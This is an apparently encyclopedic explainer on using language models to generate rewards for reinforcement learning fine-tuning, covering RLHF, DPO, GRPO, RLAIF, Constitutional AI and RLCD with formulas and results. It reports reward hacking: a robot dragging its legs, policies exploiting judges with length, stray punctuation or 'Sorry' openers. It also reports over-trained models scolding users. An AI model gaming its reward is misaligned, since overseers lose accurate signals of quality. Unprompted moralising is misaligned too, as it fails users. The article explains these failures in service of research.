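# Using language models to generate rewards for reinforcement learning fine-tuning

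## How a language model's output becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes after pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Each answer gets a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

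The reward for training a chatbot traditionally comes from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices so that it can score new answers in their place. People are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get the reward from a language model instead. A language model can grade an answer, write a good and a bad answer on request, check an answer's claims against an encyclopedia, or answer the same question many times to show how much its answers agree. A reward computed in one of these ways, without a human label on the answer being scored, is a model-derived reward. These rewards differ in what a policy can learn from them and in how much it can train on them before a higher reward no longer reflects a better answer.

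### The objective and the KL penalty

Take a prompt $x$, say a request for a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The policy $\pi_\theta$ produces an answer $y$, and a reward function $r(x,y)$ turns the two into a single number. Training tries to raise the average of that number over many prompts and many sampled answers, but hardly anyone maximises the reward alone. The usual objective, as stated by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracts a cost for drifting away from the starting point:

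$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from it. The second term, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, is $\beta$ times the average of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as the reference model does contributes $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, while one whose probability has not changed contributes nothing.

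Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying this price. A learned reward is accurate only on the kind of answers it was built from, so the policy should stay near them; and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. How tight the leash is can be worked out exactly, because the objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

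$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns a single point more, the best policy favours the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7 to 1 with $\beta=1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$. The same error in the reward therefore changes the policy more when $\beta$ is smaller.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Where does $r$ come from? For mathematics there may be an answer key, but there is none for a polite refusal or a readable summary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. RLHF therefore collects preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such pairs to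 scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points, about 95%. To fit the scores, engineers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The score from this preference model, which many papers call a reward model, serves as the reward.

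This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same hidden scores, although annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring those differences can bias the scores. The formula doesn't require the annotator to be a person, so a language model can supply the labels without changes to any later step.

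### Three ways to train on a reward

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF. The policy generates a batch of answers, and the preference model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected score. PPO then makes answers that score above this prediction more likely and the others less likely, with a clipping rule that limits how much each update can change the policy. This is online training, meaning that the policy's newest answers are scored as it changes. PPO is computationally demanding because it keeps several large networks in memory and constantly samples new answers.

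Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop most of it. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the best solution given above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and no preference model at all:

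$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair. The weight is one half for every pair at the start, when the policy and reference are identical, and shrinks towards zero as the policy learns the pair. When the researchers removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

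DPO in this form is offline training. The pairs are labelled once, before training, and answers the policy learns to write later are never scored. With a model-derived reward, a policy trained offline can learn the labeller's mistakes but cannot find new ones. A policy trained online can find new mistakes, but it also gets corrections on its current answers, which a fixed set of pairs cannot provide.

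Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, is online like PPO but has no value function. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage, the number that decides how hard training pushes it up or down, is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

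With four answers the arithmetic fits in a small table.

| Rewards of the four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.7025 | 0.00433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

A single correct answer among three wrong ones gets a large positive advantage. When all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The bottom row is the most concerning when a language model assigns the scores, because a difference of 0.01 points, which might be noise in the grader, produces the same advantages as the difference between right and wrong.

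The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers agree. It cites a proposal to leave out the division, though a rare correct answer to a very hard question then counts for less. The KL penalty is optional here too. Standard GRPO puts it in the loss rather than the reward, and some recent work drops it. *AgentMath* (2025), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it to encourage exploration, following an earlier training recipe called DAPO. Omitting the penalty is easier to defend when the reward comes from an answer key than when it comes from a fallible grader, because the penalty is one of the few things keeping the policy near answers that the grader can score properly.

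### What human labels cost

All three algorithms need labels, which for some tasks are slow and expensive to produce by hand. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which professional fact-checkers took about 9 minutes to check one model-written biography of a well-known person, and annotating 505 biographies cost about 2,000 dollars. Tian and colleagues trained on ten biographies each of 296 people in a small experiment with a single type of prompt. At the same rates, checking those 2,960 texts by hand would have taken 444 hours and cost nearly 12,000 dollars.

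Online training requires much more human checking. A run that samples 16 biographies for each of 10,000 people produces 160,000 texts, which would take 24,000 hours to check, and training has to wait for the labels. The labels cannot be collected in advance because the policy has not yet written the answers. Online training therefore uses human feedback only through a preference model, which predicts how people would judge texts that nobody has read.

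### Where the information comes from

When a language model replaces the human, the rewards it produces fall into four groups, according to the source of any information they add to what the policy already had about the answer.

The most direct approach is to use a language model as a judge, prompting or training it to score or compare answers. The judge relies on what it learned in its own training and on the instructions in its prompt. When a judge supplies the preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Constitutional AI, developed by the AI company Anthropic, is an early and influential example. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that RLAIF replaces the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that a model does, so the result depends on how well the two match and on how the judge's bias affects later learning. Some designs let the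 judge abstain. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) had a small model compare stretches of traffic at a simulated crossroads and discarded every pair on which it reported no clear preference.

Preference labels can also come from the prompts used to generate the replies. The RLCD method asks a model for a harmless reply and then a harmful one, and labels the first as better without evaluating either. This avoids errors by a judge model, but the label is wrong whenever the first reply isn't actually better.

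Unlike either of these, a comparison with a source text or search results brings in facts from outside a language model. For a summary, the test is textual entailment, or whether the article supports what the summary states. For biographies, Tian and colleagues used FactScore, a program that has a language model split the answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller model then checks each claim against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims, called factual precision, can serve as a reward. Such comparisons work only when the software can find a good source, and the checking model also makes mistakes.

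Finally, a reward can be intrinsic, meaning that it is computed from the policy's own agreement and confidence. Tian and colleagues also tried a similar method. They turned each claim into a question, had a language model (typically the one they were going to fine-tune) answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. If 14 of the 20 answers name the cello, the score is 0.7. The method relies on evidence that large language models are fairly well calibrated, meaning that they tend to be right more often when they are more confident. It needs no source text or stronger model, but it gives a false claim the maximum score of 1 if the model repeats the same error in all 20 answers.

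Real systems mix these sources, for example by giving a judge search results to read. Distinguishing them is still useful because each source fails differently, and a policy tends to learn to exploit those failures during training.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's output. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a key. In the usual form, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise. For code, the checking program runs unit tests to see whether the code produces the required output. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) list the limits of such rewards in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A verifiable reward needs a question with a known answer or a precise specification, and it often arrives only at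 the end of a long chain of reasoning, without showing which step went wrong. It also measures quality narrowly, since a correct proof can be unreadable.

Liu, Shi and Sun mention work in which the language model GPT-4o marks medical answers as correct or incorrect. GRPO receives each mark as a 1 or a 0 and treats it exactly as it would a mark from an answer key. But an answer's wording can persuade a language model to give the wrong mark, whereas a fixed program applying a correct key gives the right one however strange the answer looks.

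### Rewards for games and robots

"Reward generation" can also refer to research in which the learner is a game agent or a robot rather than a language model. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 read the record of a negotiation over books, hats and balls and answered whether the agent had bargained in the user's chosen style, such as stubbornly. The answer became a reward of 1 or 0. With three worked examples per style, the trained agents showed the right style 80% of the time on average, compared with 33% using a conventional classifier trained on the same examples and 84% using the true reward. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a simulator's source code, writes the reward function as a Python program, and revises the best of 16 candidates after seeing how training on them went. The abstract reports that these programs beat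 human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, but the detailed results show that this share includes ties (all 9 tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other). A reward program scores only what its writer chose to measure. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that was told to trot but earned the full reward for forward motion by pulling itself along on its front legs and dragging the hind ones. ROOT adds a model that takes in video of the trained robot and describes what is wrong with its gait, and the system also keeps a record of every earlier attempt. On a three-beat canter, it reached 70.5% on a measure of correct footfalls, compared with 0.8% for Eureka. Video models are not reliable graders either. The panel of these models that rated the finished gaits gave 3.94 out of 5 to a rival method's "trot" whose measured accuracy was 0.0%.

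### Reward hacking

The robot dragging its hind legs is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. This also happens with text, and it can be hard to foresee. Suppose a judge marks summaries out of ten and adds a tenth of a point for each extra sentence, whatever the sentence contains. The reference model's summaries are all four to six sentences long, so the flaw changes their relative scores by at most 0.2 points, and the judge agrees with human readers nearly every time. During training, longer summaries become more common because they score slightly higher, and the policy then tries even longer ones. A 40-sentence summary gets 3.5 points more than a five-sentence one, although readers don't want a summary that long. The judge hasn't changed, but the policy now writes summaries on which the judge's error is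 large.

Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a reward can be accurate on average over the answers people collected but badly wrong on the answers that optimisation selects. They list repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated text as typical results. The figure most often quoted in a judge's favour is its agreement with human labels before training, which is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform during training. Experiments have found that the gap between the two grows as training continues. The same problem can arise without training when a system writes many answers and keeps the top-scoring one, because each extra answer is another chance to include one that is scored too highly. Common defences are the KL penalty, averaging several preference models so that the quirks of one matter less, and subtracting points where the score is uncertain. These defences reduce how much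 the policy gains from scoring errors but don't supply the correct scores.

A reward can also strongly influence a policy without improving it. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Connect Four with a reward for winning, and in some runs added a reward for individual moves. The move reward came from hand-written rules rather than a language model, which makes the test cleaner. Agents trained on wins alone won 57.2% of their games, compared with 46.7% when the move reward was added and 2.8% when its sign was reversed. Three training runs per condition are too few to establish that the added reward did harm, and in one of the three it made no difference. Performance collapsed in every run with the sign reversed, so the agents were plainly learning from the move reward, but in its intended direction it did not make them better players.

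## A model choosing the better of two answers

In 2022 Anthropic trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests using RLAIF, in which a language model, rather than a human annotator, picks the better of two answers. The following year, researchers at Google compared the method directly with human labelling.

### Constitutional AI step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They began with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, even with requests it should have refused. They described the behavior they wanted instead in a "constitution", a set of short principles in plain English. They used 16 principles in the first stage of training and 16 in the second, and acknowledge that they chose them ad hoc.

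In the first, supervised stage, the model gets a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and its first answer recommends an app. The model then gets a fixed instruction to critique that answer, and writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. Given a further instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, with a principle drawn at random for each round. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference.

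In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate judge, usually a pre-trained model without chat training, receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One of the principles asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The prompt ends where the judge would write the letter of its choice, and the researchers read off the probability it assigns to each letter. If (A) has a probability of 0.29 and (B) 0.21, with the rest spread over other continuations, dividing each by their sum gives 0.58 and 0.42. These two numbers form a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that (A) had the higher probability.

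The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons, all labeled by a model, and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, all labeled by people. Reinforcement learning then ran exactly as in RLHF, starting from the model that had written the pairs.

Crowdworkers talked to the finished models and chose between their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained this way less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They told these crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explains its objection over one that dodges the question. The human harmlessness labels were collected earlier, under instructions that did not mention dodging, and probably taught the models trained on them to dodge. The result therefore gives more support to the idea that a principle is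 easier to change than a hundred thousand old labels, and less to the idea that a model labels more accurately than people do.

Training for too long also damaged the policy. It scolded users, or added reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did drawing the principle for each label from a set of 16 instead of always using the same one. The researchers judged both changes only by reading samples.

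### What a 0.58 label teaches

To train on soft labels, the preference model minimises a loss that counts both outcomes. Write $p$ for the judge's probability that the first answer is better and $\Delta$ for the gap between the two scores, $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$:

$$\ell(\Delta)=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, or equivalently when the gap $\Delta$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap is zero for a label of 0.5, 0.32 points for 0.58, and 4.6 points for 0.99. With a hard label, $p=1$ and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, and they suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

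Suppose a user asks how to remove a tick. One answer recommends a lit match and the other petroleum jelly. Both are bad advice, but the judge must choose one, and it gives the petroleum jelly answer a probability of 0.58, perhaps because that answer is more politely worded. The pair becomes training data like any other. If the preference model fits this label exactly and the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is 1.4 times as likely to give the petroleum jelly answer as the match answer with $\beta=1$, and 25 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. The label doesn't show that both answers are bad, since two excellent answers could get the same 0.58. The policy can learn to recommend tweezers only if other pairs train the preference model to score that answer higher.

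The number also mixes up how sure the judge is with how much better the answer is. A judge can be 99% sure that one summary is better only because the other has a misplaced comma, and the Bradley–Terry formula still turns that into a gap of 4.6 points. The problem became visible when Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before choosing (chain of thought). The written reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probability of the letter that followed was close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers then restricted every probability to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which limits the gap from any one label to 0.41 points. This helped more than a range of 0.2 to 0.8.

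### Human labels against a model's labels

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so it could not show whether a policy trained on AI labels alone would match one trained on human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task they trained one preference model on the existing human labels and another on soft labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model they used. People who didn't know the task's labels then ranked the finished policies' answers, with three raters for each set.

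The order of the two answers affected the judge's choice. Lee and colleagues measured this by showing the judge each pair of summaries in both orders. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, usually the first. PaLM 2 XS did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To correct for this position bias, they averaged the scores from the two orders. If an answer scores 0.70 when it comes first and 0.46 when it comes second, its label is 0.58, even though the judge preferred a different answer each time. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) instead treats a pair as a draw when the judge's preference changes with the order. Averaging stops the policy from learning from the order, but if the order almost entirely determined both scores, the average is close to 0.5 and carries little information about the answers.

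The table shows how often raters preferred the first-named policy. "Start" is the policy before reinforcement learning. Trained policies wrote longer summaries (about 160 characters, compared with 132 before training), and length can sway raters, so the adjusted figures are estimates for summaries of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
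| RLAIF over start | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over start | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with a judge of the policy's size, over start | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Judge's score as reward, over start | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

Raters had no significant preference between the policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels. On the harmless dialogue task, they judged each answer separately and rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label from GPT-4 cost 6 cents and a human label cost 67 cents.

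More than half of the apparent gain on summaries disappears when length is taken into account, whether the labels came from humans or an AI. Policies trained on either kind of label also learned to end their summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed these characters before anyone rated the summaries. To choose a checkpoint from each run, they took four with high reward, used a language model to estimate how often each beat the starting policy, read a dozen examples, and kept the best one. The win rates therefore describe a well-chosen stopping point and don't show how much longer the policy could have trained on these labels before its answers got worse.

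Before training, the judge, PaLM 2 L, matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, while human annotators matched one another on 73% to 77%. The judge's score may be high partly because the researchers had kept only the summary pairs on which annotators were highly confident, which are presumably easier. Agreement also varies with the kind of prompt. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 78% agreement on open questions but notable weaknesses on other kinds of prompt, mainly because the judge had trouble telling which answer was more helpful.

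A preference model's agreement with people did not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it. On held-out pairs of summaries, the preference model trained on human labels agreed with people 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet their policies tied. Lee and colleagues also compared AI labels from a bare prompt with labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The detailed prompt produced a less accurate preference model (74.2% compared with 77.9%), but raters preferred its policy 59% of the time. This was a single comparison between two policies, so it shows only that a less accurate preference model can produce a better policy.

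### A judge no larger than the policy

In the main experiment the judge was much larger than the policy, so the policy might simply have been picking up the larger model's ability. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes later work suggesting that much of the gain reported for RLAIF comes from using a judge stronger than the policy.

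Lee and colleagues tested a weaker judge by having PaLM 2 XS label the summaries. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs and chose by position more than half the time. Even so, raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 68% of the time, and the difference from the 71% reached with the large judge was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A weak judge can still be useful because the preference model learns from tens of thousands of labels, so random errors largely cancel out, leaving whatever the labels have in common. A stronger judge was not necessary for a gain on this task, though it may still help.

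The researchers also tried leaving out the preference model. In direct-RLAIF, the judge reads a single answer and rates it from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the probability of each number:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

A judge that puts probability 0.5 on a rating of 6, 0.3 on 7 and 0.2 on 8 gives an average score of 6.7, which becomes about 0.27 when rescaled linearly to between −1 and 1. Position bias cannot occur because the judge sees only one answer at a time. The judge can also give both pieces of bad advice about ticks a low score, whereas a comparison only shows which is better.

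With PaLM 2 XS as judge, the direct score beat the ordinary method with the same judge in 60% of side-by-side comparisons of summaries, or 56% after adjusting for length. One likely reason is that the preference model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers diverge from those in the preference model's training data, whereas the direct judge scores each new answer itself. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and training still produced a 66% win rate, so a model can learn from its own ratings at least once. The drawbacks are that the judge has to run on every answer during training and that the policy can directly exploit the judge's errors.

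### The AI label as a biased human label

A judge's random errors cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* describes one such bias, a preference for longer answers. Judges also tend to favour text written by similar models, but this matters less in RLAIF, where both answers usually come from the same model. RLCD, which its developers compared with RLAIF, avoids these biases because it has no judge.

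*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge's preference probability as a biased estimate of the human one. Collecting more AI labels measures the judge's probability more precisely but doesn't bring it closer to the human one.

Xia and colleagues say that adding some human labels to the AI labels does not in general remove the judge's bias. For example, suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people do in 55%. Pooling 1,000 human labels with 99,000 AI labels gives a rate of 69.85%, almost the same as the judge's. Lee and colleagues had tried pooling on summaries, with far more than 1,000 human labels. They got a 71% win rate over the starting policy, compared with 74% from human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

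The human labels do more good as a measuring instrument. In the method that Xia and colleagues call debiased DPO, the judge also labels the $n$ pairs that people have labelled, so each of those pairs has a human label $Z_i$ and an AI label $\hat Z_i$. The other $N$ pairs have only an AI label. With $\ell$ for the DPO loss on one pair, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left[\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i)-\ell(\pi;Z_i)\right]$$

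The first sum is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second estimates how far those labels distort the loss, and subtracting it removes the distortion on average. In the example, the judge would choose the longer answer 15 percentage points too often on the 1,000 shared pairs, and the correction would subtract that excess across all 99,000 pairs. If the judge and people disagree on 30% of the shared pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With only 100 shared pairs, the standard error would be 5.3 points, so the number of human labels limits how precisely the correction can remove the bias, however many AI labels there are.

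The weights $w_i$ are needed when the two sets of answers come from different models. Each weight is the pair's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. If each answer is ten times as likely under the first model, the pair has a weight of 100, so a few unusual pairs can dominate the correction.

According to the abstract, the corrected methods performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. But the correction fixes an average, so the label on any single pair may still be wrong. It also can only detect biases that show up in the answers people have labelled, and a policy trained online soon produces answers unlike those.

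### How Anthropic uses AI preferences now

The agreement rates and prices from these experiments apply to the models used, which are now several generations old. Developers have since trained judges specifically to reason before they score. Anthropic still uses the basic step, in which a model ranks answers against a written standard.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) replace the old list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasons, and they say it plays a crucial role in training. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data, including conversations to which the constitution is relevant, responses in line with its values, and "rankings of possible responses". A ranking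 of four responses yields six preference pairs. Anthropic says this data can be used to train future versions of Claude, and traces the approach to the Constitutional AI techniques it has used on Claude since 2023.

Rankings are now one of several training methods. In a technical post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic credits three steps with reducing misaligned behaviour in its tests: training on synthetic documents that fit the constitution, supervised training on good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in a varied set of environments. Anthropic's shorter *Teaching Claude why* adds that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that it worked better to teach the model to explain why some actions are better than others.

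The announcement does not say whether the rankings are used to train a preference model, as in 2022, or to train the policy in some other way. It also gives no figure for how many human labels are still used, or for how often Claude's rankings match the choices people would make.

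## Preference labels fixed by the prompt: RLCD

RLAIF samples both answers in a pair from the same prompt, so they are often about equally good or bad, and when they are, the judge's label is mostly noise. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, introduced reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, which samples the two answers from contrasting prompts and uses the prompts, instead of a judge, to determine the label.

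### Writing the two prompts

The procedure starts with a pre-trained model without chat training and a conversation in which the assistant speaks next. A script makes two copies of the conversation and adds a different short description in parentheses before the assistant's reply in each, such as "harmless response" in one and "harmful response" in the other. The model continues each copy once, and the two replies become a preference pair, with the reply to the positive prompt marked as preferred. Yang and colleagues did this for about 40,000 conversations per task. They trained a preference model on the pairs and used it to train the policy with PPO and a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

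The researchers give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the answers don't differ in unrelated ways. The second rule often deserves more attention, because a hint of a few words was usually enough to separate the answers. For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions, matching the 16 principles given to the judge in Constitutional AI, and drew one pair at random each time. They also marked the assistant's earlier turns with the opposite description to sharpen the contrast.

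One of the paper's examples is a conversation about ruining someone's reputation. The assistant has already suggested forging a document, and the user now wants to call the person something offensive. With an ordinary prompt, one reply suggests a tweet and the other recommends making the claim more general. Both help the user, yet the judge gave the second a 0.577 probability of being better, a stronger preference than it showed on 60% of pairs. With RLCD's prompts, the first reply is clearly better because it warns that the claim is probably false and could seriously affect the person's life, while the second cheerfully tells the user to go ahead without any justification.

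### What the preference model learns

The label depends only on which prompt produced an answer, so the preference model learns to tell the two prompts apart from the answers alone. Write $p_+(y)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ after the positive prompt and $p_-(y)$ for its probability after the negative one. If a pair contains one answer from each, Bayes' rule gives the chance that $y_1$ is the positive one:

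$$P(y_1\text{ is positive})=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_+(y_1)}{p_-(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_+(y_2)}{p_-(y_2)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log\left(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\right)$ as the hidden score. A refusal that is 20 times as likely after the positive prompt scores 3.0, and an encouraging reply that is a tenth as likely scores −2.3. But the formula rewards any difference between the two sets of answers. If replies open with "Sorry" four times as often after the positive prompt, the opening adds 1.4 points. In early tests, when the descriptions mentioned politeness, the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Yang and colleagues therefore removed many of those mentions.

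The formula also shows how RLCD differs from context distillation, an older method that fine-tunes a model on its own answers to the positive prompt so that it answers the same way without the prompt. A perfectly distilled model would reproduce $p_+$. Under the KL-penalised objective, RLCD's best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\left(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\right)^{1/\beta}$. With a small $\beta$, this policy can favour answers typical of the positive prompt much more strongly than $p_+$ does.

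### Results against RLAIF and context distillation

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, to give harmless replies, helpful replies and good story outlines. The preference pairs came from either LLaMA-7B or the larger LLaMA-30B. For each comparison between two trained policies, people rated 200 pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 8, and GPT-4 picked the better answer in 1,000 pairs. The researchers converted the human ratings into two scores that add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

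| Task | Model that wrote the pairs | Human scores, RLCD – RLAIF | GPT-4 choices, RLCD – RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 7B | 5.62 – 3.38 | 84.8% – 15.2% |
| Helpfulness | 7B | 5.88 – 3.12 | 85.4% – 14.6% |
| Story outlines | 7B | 5.97 – 3.03 | 78.5% – 21.5% |
| Harmlessness | 30B | 4.71 – 4.29 | 60.3% – 39.7% |
| Helpfulness | 30B | 4.51 – 4.49 | 47.8% – 52.2% |
| Story outlines | 30B | 4.76 – 4.24 | 35.9% – 64.1% |

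RLCD's large lead with the 7B model mostly disappears with the 30B model. On story outlines, human raters slightly prefer RLCD, while GPT-4 clearly favors RLAIF. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 disagrees with human raters more often when the answers are of this quality.

Length may explain part of the result for helpfulness. With 7B data, RLCD's helpful replies averaged 118 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with roughly 35 for RLAIF. When the prompt asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLAIF policy's reply was only that he was an American inventor and businessman, while the RLCD policy's was a long paragraph about the light bulb and his other inventions. A longer reply can be more useful, but these scores do not separate usefulness from length, unlike the adjusted figures for RLAIF and RLHF. With 30B data, however, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines even though RLCD's were longer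 (139 tokens compared with 89).

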